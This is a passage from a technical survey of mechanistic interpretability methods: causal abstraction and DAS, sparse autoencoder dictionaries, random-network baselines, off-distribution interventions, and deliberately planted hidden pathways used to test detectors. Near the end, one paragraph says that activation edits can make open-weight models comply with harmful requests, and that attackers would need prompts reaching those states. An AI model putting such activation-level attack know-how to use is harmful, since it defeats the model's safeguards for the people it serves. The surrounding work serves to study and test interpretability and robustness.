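The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input produces a distinct activation, a complicated enough function can recover the input from the activation and then compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. After a swap, the function can convert the new value into an activation that makes the network produce the predicted output. The function is then carrying out the algorithm itself, and the network could match a completely different algorithm just as well.

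Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumptions are reasonable for language models, though the third can fail in theory. They also show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

A proof that such a function exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so they repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, replacing the rotation in DAS with a small invertible neural network. With rotations, the match had been good in the first layer and poor in the third, which suggested where the network stored its intermediate answers. The more flexible function matched nearly perfectly in every layer, so the results no longer suggested a location. The same method also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

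They then tested Pythia models on identifying indirect objects. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two names introduced. The flexible function matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects, so it has no mechanism for the algorithm to describe. The theorem doesn't cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

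Even with the flexible functions, IIA stayed at about 50% for the algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a function that was still too simple. More importantly, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't been used to fit the function, although the functions did work on new sentences with familiar names. The function had learned about particular names instead of finding a general variable, so testing on new names exposes at least some false matches.

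### What a linear mapping buys

Restricting the mapping to rotations limits how much of the algorithm the mapping itself can carry out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows why this matters, using a circuit with two intermediate variables for the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and nothing uses D₁.

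This circuit does not seem to compare the two pairs by checking each and combining the answers. But define two new variables:

B₁ = D₁

B₂ = 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise

B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and the output is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ are equal. In the new variables, the circuit is the two-step algorithm. Setting B₁ by hand would require changing D₁ and also replacing the rule for D₂, which is a strange way to set one variable. Equality is not a linear function of the two values being compared, so a rule that allowed only linear mappings would exclude this translation.

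On Geiger, Harding and Icard's account, a claim that a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a class of permitted mappings. Without that class, the claim is incomplete, just as "the effect of ablating this head" is incomplete without the value that replaces the head's output.

One reason to choose the linear class for language models is that a transformer's heads and MLPs read the residual stream through weight matrices, which are linear, so they can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. The model may be unable to use information that only an elaborate function could recover. Sutter and colleagues' experiments give another reason. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear match improved as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible function matched almost perfectly from the start.

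The evidence that models store their variables linearly is hard to judge. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no nonlinear variable with a demonstrated causal role in a pretrained large language model, but most of the studies they list looked only for linear ones. Some smaller recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, do store variables nonlinearly. They use a vector's direction for a symbol's identity and its length for the symbol's position, and no rotation can separate the two.

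Restricting the map to be linear doesn't guarantee a correct explanation either. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found a linear match that was more accurate than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found above-chance matches in random networks when the hidden layer was far wider than the input. A rotation can also succeed through a hidden pathway that natural inputs never activate. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and say they cannot formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps. The best evidence for a particular linear map is probably that it still works on new names and sentence structures, and that the same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the network.

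### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to propose an algorithm first. The autoencoder produces a dictionary of features, and researchers then look for circuits among them. If every dictionary for a given model contained the same basic features, researchers would have less freedom in choosing variables.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. To find out what a larger dictionary adds, they inserted its features into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one reconstructed the model's activations better. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, but those with a close counterpart usually made it worse because the dictionary then included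 the same information twice.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so the smallest dictionary had been missing real information. The 43% figure depends on the cutoff for a "close counterpart", which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data.

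But a larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's features instead of just adding to them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so it describes a blue square with two features. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. Training rewards descriptions that use few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even though the six simpler features contain the same information.

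Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original features, so these breakdowns are incomplete.

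The choice of dictionary changes which interventions are available. With the six-feature dictionary, a researcher can remove "blue" and affect every blue shape. The nine-feature dictionary has no single feature for blue, and removing "blue square" leaves blue circles unchanged. Both interventions have exact, repeatable effects, but "the model has a feature for blue squares" is partly a statement about the dictionary. Features are not arbitrary, though. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the features had a close counterpart.

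### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis involved many tests and did not correct for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) think their field has a deeper form of the same problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier predicted the sentiment from the activations better than chance. They also cite earlier reports that sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction produced plausible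 explanations of random networks.

The classifier's result is true in a sense. A random network scrambles a sentence but can preserve a lot of information about which words were in it, and those words are a clue to the sentiment. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues propose a simple check, which is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and see whether the result for the trained network is clearly stronger. When they applied this to classifiers like the one above, some discoveries disappeared and others became much weaker. They call this check "a very low bar". It would expose Sutter and colleagues' flexible functions, which matched untrained models perfectly, but it would not help anyone choose between two XOR algorithms that both fit the same trained network.

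An fMRI study found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon, and correcting for the number of statistical tests was enough to remove it. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" attributes similar false findings in interpretability to a lack of identification, meaning that the evidence researchers collect often fits many explanations equally well.

### Choosing the variables

Causal inference starts with a set of variables, and its methods can't determine whether they are the right ones. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head makes a model more truthful. "Truthful" might mean that the model's statements are correct, or that they agree with what it would say in other contexts. The head may affect one of these variables without affecting the other. Researchers can measure both effects by intervening on the head, but the results can't show which variable should be called truthfulness.

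On this view, every causal explanation in terms of human concepts includes a judgement made before the experiments, which no experiment can fully check. Automatic methods still require judgement, but at different steps. Someone chose the autoencoder's training data and dictionary size, and someone read the examples that activated a feature and decided to call it "Einstein". Researchers may have a huge number of causal models to test with one set of variables, but there are many times more under all the sets they never considered.

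If the judgement is unavoidable, researchers can at least make it easy to dispute by publishing a definition of each variable in ordinary language, along with hand-labelled examples. Another researcher who disagrees about what counts as truthful can then relabel the examples and see whether the result changes.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues describe an interpretability task as a choice of three things: the causal questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a way of measuring errors. People can reasonably choose differently depending on their goals, but this doesn't make the results subjective. Once they have chosen, how well a given explanation performs is a fact about the network. Several explanations may tie for first place, and researchers can report that too.

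### Do explanations need to be unique?

Some differences between explanations that pass the same tests are harmless. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 for a neuron's two states does not change the explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which make identical predictions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues therefore ask for a unique explanation only up to differences that the researcher has declared acceptable in advance, such as a rotation of the activation space. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the more pragmatic view that if an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations do too.

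Which differences between explanations are acceptable depends on how the explanation will be used. In an example from the online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a model has two inputs that are always equal, but only the first affects the output. A simpler model in which the second input causes the output can pass the formal test for causal abstraction, even though the second input has no effect in the original model. This wrong explanation would be good enough for predicting outputs while the inputs stay equal, but not for changing the output by changing the second input alone.

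A commenter on the post suggests stating that the simpler model holds only when the inputs are equal. The post's author agrees that this condition would make the predictions correct but denies that it would make the model a good account of the mechanism. With the condition, users would at least know when to stop trusting the explanation.

In this case, running the model once with unequal inputs can eliminate the wrong explanation, much as setting A and B to different values eliminated three of the four rules in the earlier two-copy network. Richer tests also helped in other cases. Testing the Pythia models with new names exposed false matches. When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute several logic gates at once, they found fewer explanations per gate, although the number levelled off after four gates. But researchers have to compromise, because a broader set of tests takes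 more runs to measure accurately and a narrower set leaves more explanations tied.

Some rival explanations cannot be distinguished by any experiment. The circuit with D₁ and D₂ and the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ make the same predictions for every intervention, provided that one translates the interventions as well as the variables. In the school example, by contrast, a coin toss could have distinguished the rival explanations. When two descriptions make the same predictions for every intervention, researchers have to choose which one to use. One option is to prefer simple or linear mappings.

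### An audit of stated assumptions

Readers need to know any assumptions about mappings, features or missing pathways that an explanation depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state them. None of the 30 papers in their larger sample had a section on identification assumptions. Depending on how strictly one applies the rules, 19 to 26 of them used a score such as faithfulness or IIA to support a causal claim without separately explaining why the score would justify it.

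Zero out of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the sample can't show how common the practice is in the field. The two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could hardly have found a section on assumptions, which would be in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

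A smaller audit of ten papers is more informative because it included a search of the main text, though only one person did the coding. It also found no sections dedicated to assumptions, but six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions to some extent, which matters more to a reader than a separate heading. Lin and Liu's summaries of other work also need checking. Lin and Liu say that about a third of the features in Leask and colleagues' larger dictionary were missing from the smaller one, but the comparison described above gives 43%.

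The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that a paper should do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each main assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the evidence that would count against it.
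5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They expect some researchers to object that such sections would become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that evidence could contradict. The rule would apply only to papers that make causal claims and wouldn't require any particular theory of causation.

Lin and Liu apply the rule to the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Under this rule, the researchers who proposed the circuit would have had to state that it contains every route by which the model identifies the indirect object, that patching does not switch on other routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Critics could usefully have challenged the first assumption, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues' results on the model's mistakes count against it.

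## Interventions that create states the model never reaches

An intervention can switch on a part of a model that does nothing on ordinary inputs. Consider a network whose input X is 0 or 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A + 3|A − B|.

On both inputs A equals B, so the second term is zero and Y equals A. But if a researcher sets B to 1 while X is 0, Y becomes 3. The effect is real, since the equation for Y contains B, and anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same number. But it doesn't show how the network gets from X to Y when nobody intervenes. Intervening on A is also misleading, even though Y equals A on both inputs. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes Y equal 4, whereas Y is 1 when the input itself makes A equal 1.

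Forcing A and B apart was harmless in the earlier two-copy network, but here it also turns on the term 3|A − B|.

An output of 3 would at least look suspicious, because the network never produces it naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example with no such warning. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄,

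and h₁ equals h₂ on every input, so the two always cancel. On one input, all four values are 1 and y is 1. On another, the values are (3, 3, −1, −1) and y is −1. Copying h₂ from the second input into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and y becomes −1, exactly the second input's output. A researcher would probably conclude that h₂ determines the answer, when h₃ and h₄ do. Grant and colleagues think trained models are unlikely to contain such exact cancellation, but an intervention can also get the right answer by the wrong route in other ways.

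Researchers call a state off-distribution if it is unlike any the model reaches on natural inputs. A hidden pathway is computation that natural inputs leave inactive but an intervention can switch on.

### Mixing two natural states

Patching part of an activation combines values from two runs, and the combination may be unnatural even if both runs were ordinary. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a point c. Two of these states, c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r), lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second state gives c + (r, r), which is about 1.41r from c and therefore outside the disc.

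Grant and colleagues prove a general version. A set of states contains the result of every such swap only if each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. If the set is convex, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. When coordinates constrain each other, as A and B do in the opening network, at least one swap leaves the natural region. The theorem does not show that most swaps do, or that they land far outside it.

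Patching a whole attention head can also create a state the model never reaches on its own, because the head's output and the rest of the residual stream then come from different prompts.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move a model's activations:

- adding the average difference between two kinds of prompt
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them
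- swapping a subspace found by Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap

Grant and colleagues compared the resulting activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. The autoencoder did so even though nobody had edited any of its features. They stress that these results don't show that conclusions reached with the methods are wrong.

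### When leaving the natural region matters

Suppose the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and an intervention adds a vector v to h for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, and everything that depends on h only through W stays the same. The new state may be very unnatural, but the change doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in some other context.

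The paper's example of a hidden pathway is a network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, the researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
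| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention succeeds in both cases, so a 100% success rate would not reveal that it works through different units. In case 1 it works through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. In case 2 it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A state.

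An intervention can also leave the model's behaviour unchanged in one context and alter it in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. Normally, a signal below 1 never produces C, but once the intervention has switched on unit 3, any signal above 0.75 does. A researcher who tested the intervention only with signals below 0.75 would miss this change, and nobody can test every context.

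A divergence can invalidate some claims without affecting others. In the table, the claim "adding this vector makes the network answer A" is true in both cases, but "the vector makes the network answer A in the way it normally does" is false in case 1. Even a change v with Wv = 0 can undermine a claim about individual weights, because the products summed in the matrix multiplication may change even when their sum does not.

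### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can succeed by combining two directions, neither of which changes the output when patched alone. One is inert, meaning that the activation along it differs between the two prompts but later computation ignores it. The other is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but the activation along it is the same on both prompts.

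Their smallest example is a network with three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output always equals the input, which h₃ carries through the model. The value h₁ is inert, meaning it doesn't affect the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every input. Suppose a researcher patches the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂, but the patch can only move the state along the combined direction, so it adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃ alone would give the same output.

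Transformers have many inert directions. In each layer of GPT-2 small, the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that records which of the two names comes first in an indirect object prompt. They searched the MLP in layer 8 and, for comparison, the residual stream just after that layer. Both sites lie between the S-inhibition heads, which send this information, and the name movers, which use it.

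| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

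(For the residual stream, "inert" means that the name movers cannot use it to decide where to attend.)

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit difference, although replacing all of the MLP's neurons slightly increased it. Removing the inert part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks easily.

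They expect such misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They acknowledge that the layer 8 MLP might instead carry the information in two subspaces whose effects cancel, but they consider this unlikely because nearly exact cancellation would have to be common across many layers.

### What the dispute turned on

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that directions of this kind will be common in MLPs. But they reject the word "illusion" and call the phenomenon "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

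Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects the correct direction, h₃, in the small network. Removing the inert part of h₃ leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original effect remains.

That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but say it would make the result worse, while the algebra shows the opposite. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. This network's output depends on the hidden values only through the direction (0, 2, 1), so removing the inert part of any direction leaves only that one, unless the whole direction is inert. The rescaled test therefore accepts both directions and cannot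 detect the illusion that the example was meant to illustrate. In GPT-2 the MLP affects the stream through 768 dimensions, so the test can accept some directions and reject others.

The two groups also interpreted the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues point out that the direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, on a task that the model gets right more than 90% of the time, and conclude that DAS failed to find anything. They add that a percentage fall in logit difference can look large when little has changed. Lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, cuts the logit difference by about 50%. But GPT-2 starts with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and a fall of 46.7% would bring them to roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in an MLP that seems to contribute nothing to the task.

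Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change single facts, for example making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested each direction on the same pair of facts used to train it. A search that can adjust thousands of numbers to fit one example will easily succeed, and the direction it finds may not work for any other fact. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

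The underlying disagreement is about units. Whether the direction is misleading depends partly on which mappings between a model and an explanation a researcher allows. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the small network's hidden values can make the misleading direction look like the one that carries the input. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They resist mixing them because attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions.

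The positions have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. Both sides accept that patching the direction in the MLP changes GPT-2's preference between the names. The results of replacing the whole MLP and randomising its weights are good evidence against the further claim that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to carry the names' order.

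### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody could settle the question directly, because nobody knows for certain which mechanism a trained model uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to trained models themselves. A planted unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit therefore outputs exactly zero on all those prompts, and the model behaves as before. An intervention that pushes u·x above b switches the unit on.

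Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The planted units affected the model in one of four ways:

- directly, as new units that are normally silent
- by driving one existing neuron
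- by driving 64 existing neurons
- by driving 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual

They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, using activation patching, average differences and several versions of DAS. Because they could switch the planted pathways off, they could tell which interventions depended on those pathways. If an intervention gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success through the wrong mechanism.

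In Liu and Chen's tests, an intervened activation's distance from natural ones poorly distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation and distance from the local natural region both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, because the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. On the agreement task, neither distance scored above 0.62.

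Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention can change the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger intervention. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction, was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 to 0.82.

Distance did better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked which ones the planted pathways dominated. Distance to the nearest natural activation then scored between 0.53 and 0.84. But researchers usually base claims about mechanisms on successful interventions, and distance was a poor guide among those.

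### Checking what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at the computation after the intervention. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, and calculate

score = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin,

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the answer that the intervention produced, and negative scores count as zero. Suppose a typical natural margin is 4, and an intervention produces "she" with a margin of 3. If clamping turns this into a margin of 1 for "he", the answer has lost 4 and the score is 1. If clamping changes nothing, the score is 0, however unusual the original activation was.

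This test detected wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges. Part of this performance follows from how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. The new silent units have a natural range of zero, so clamping switches them off, which is almost the definition itself.

The pathways that kept every neuron in range are a fairer test. For these, Liu and Chen also tried projecting each layer's activity onto a region formed by its nearest natural neighbours before clamping it.

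| Model | Task | Clamping alone | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.63 | 0.85 |

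Projection helped in the three larger models, but on Qwen's gender task even the combined test did no better than chance. Some of these rows are based on only a few configurations. Individual results can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853.

### Searches that find the shortcut

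When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models containing pathways that pushed units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task came mainly through those pathways. The DAS training objective favors any direction that produces the target answer, even one the model doesn't normally use. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore weak evidence about the model's normal mechanism if an easier pathway to the answer is available.

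The share varied more on the agreement task, from at most 7% in GPT-2 small to about 46% in Pythia-6.9B and between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal, which made a shortcut less useful. Pathways that kept every neuron in range accounted for only 6% to 25% of successes on the gender task.

They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which activations varied most, which should have removed most of the genuine signal. When the planted pathways pushed units out of range, DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of gender examples, and the pathways dominated at least three quarters of those successes.

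These percentages depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. Pushing a unit past its threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3, which is a large change. The experiment shows that a search will often use such a pathway when the model contains one, but it doesn't measure how often trained models do.

### Are there hidden pathways in unmodified models?

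Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the original models. They counted a success as suspect if clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. For patching, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspect in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were suspect in Qwen.

Restricted searches gave a different result in one model, Qwen. When DAS could not use its original direction or the single direction of greatest variation, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task were suspect (32%). With the top four directions excluded, 47 of 155 were suspect (30%). The gender task also had some suspect cases, but the indirect-object task had none. In Pythia-6.9B, a restricted search produced 2,232 successes, and none were suspect.

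All of the suspect cases in Qwen came from interventions at the last token that pushed naturally active neurons out of range. Most of the planted pathways produced the same pattern, but Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because they could not switch off an unknown pathway and see what changed. Clamping can also trigger self-repair in later layers, so the loss it causes may differ from the pathway's real contribution.

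The low figures for ordinary interventions are evidence only against pathways the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when units left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% when they did not. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could not detect a hidden pathway that ran through attention.

### Remedies

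One remedy, from Grant and colleagues, is to add a penalty to the DAS objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing IIA. In a simulated classification task, directions trained with a version of the penalty also transferred better to classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that staying close to natural states at the point of intervention offers little protection.

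Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers instead. In GPT-2, this cut the planted pathways' share of DAS successes on the gender task from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. They have not tested the penalty on the larger models. It also failed when DAS could not use the genuine signal: DAS succeeded less often, but planted pathways still accounted for 92–100% of its successes. The penalty can steer a search towards the normal mechanism if one is available to the search, but it cannot show that one is available.

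A subtler problem is that projecting an intervened state back into the natural region can produce another unnatural state, and an effect can disappear for that reason. In Grant and colleagues' network with three units, projection moves both patched B states to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two natural A states. The network then classifies neither patched state as A, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that a hidden pathway had caused the effect. But all three units output zero at the midpoint, so the network does not classify even the average of two natural A states as A. The projection also cancelled the success in case 2, which had used unit 1. The disappearance of an effect after projection therefore does not prove that a hidden pathway was responsible.

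*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score text in order to train other models. The library automatically labels a patch pernicious if it has a large effect and its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations is large. This warning would flag a genuine success that needed a large change in activations, but would miss a hidden pathway that needed only a small one.

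Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information around the patch at the same token. This protects against the illusion they found in the MLP. But Liu and Chen intervened only in the residual stream, and the planted pathways were in later layers, so researchers who intervene there still need to check what the patch does in later layers.

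Of these options, downstream checks address the problem most directly, because they test whether the answer depends on unusual activity. A researcher can make them more informative by planting a known pathway in a copy of the model and confirming that the check finds it. Patching in both directions also helps. In the opening network, changing B from 0 to 1 makes Y large, which could suggest that B controls the answer. But changing B from 1 to 0 raises Y from 1 to 4 instead of lowering it to 0.

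### When an unnatural state is the right test

A state counts as unnatural only relative to a set of inputs. Liu and Chen defined each neuron's normal range using sentences built from a few templates, but a neuron may easily reach a value outside that range on a poem or a computer program. Testing a broader set of prompts would show whether the value is unusual for the model or only for the task.

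Some questions require unnatural states, as in the two-copy network. To test a claim that a direction has no effect on later layers, a researcher should also push activations along it much further than they normally go, because an effect that is small within the natural range might be large outside it.

Similarly, someone who adds a vector to a model's activations to control its behaviour wants to know whether this works and what else it does. Liu and Chen accept that unusual downstream computation may not undermine a claim that a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour. But such an intervention needs testing in many contexts before it is used, because Grant and colleagues' example shows that it can seem safe in one context and change the answer in another.

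Makelov and colleagues studied a practical case, ROME, which changes a fact in a model's knowledge by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. Earlier work had found that ROME succeeds even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the inert part of that direction, almost all of the intervention's effect disappeared. An edit that uses a dormant pathway can still serve its purpose, which is to change the model, but its success does not show that the layer had stored the fact.

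Robustness also concerns what a model could do in states it does not normally reach. If a small change to the activations makes a model comply with a harmful request, the weakness is real even if no ordinary conversation triggers it. It matters most when other people can alter the activations, as they can with open-weight models. An attacker limited to prompts may be unable to reach the same state, so to show that the weakness threatens a public chatbot, researchers need to find a prompt that produces that state.

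## Training data as a source of confounding

In the school example, parental attention affected both enrolment and test scores. Training data similarly shaped both a language model's activations and its replies, but once training has ended, the data cannot bias the measured effect of an activation on the output. It does cause problems when researchers decide which concept a direction represents and when they try to explain why a model has a particular mechanism.

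### Why frozen weights matter

The influences on a model's output form a simple diagram:

- training data → weights
- weights and prompt → activations
- weights, prompt and activations → output

The weights are a common cause of the activations and the output. Across models with different weights, they could make an activation and an output vary together even if neither affected the other. But an experiment on one finished model uses the same weights in every run, so they can't make the two vary together. The prompt is also a common cause, and the researcher holds it fixed by running the same prompt with and without the patch.

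The training data can reach the output only through the weights. For an activation A and an output Y,

P(Y | do(A = a), weights, data) = P(Y | do(A = a), weights).

If two datasets produced identical weights, every patch would have the same effect in both models. In Joshi and colleagues' equations for a language model, the parameters are fixed and the training data does not appear.

Training data helps explain why an effect has the size it does. Different data would have produced different weights, and the same patch might then have had a larger or smaller effect. The data is therefore a cause of the effect, but not a source of error in measuring it.

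### A correlation in the data can become a cause in the model

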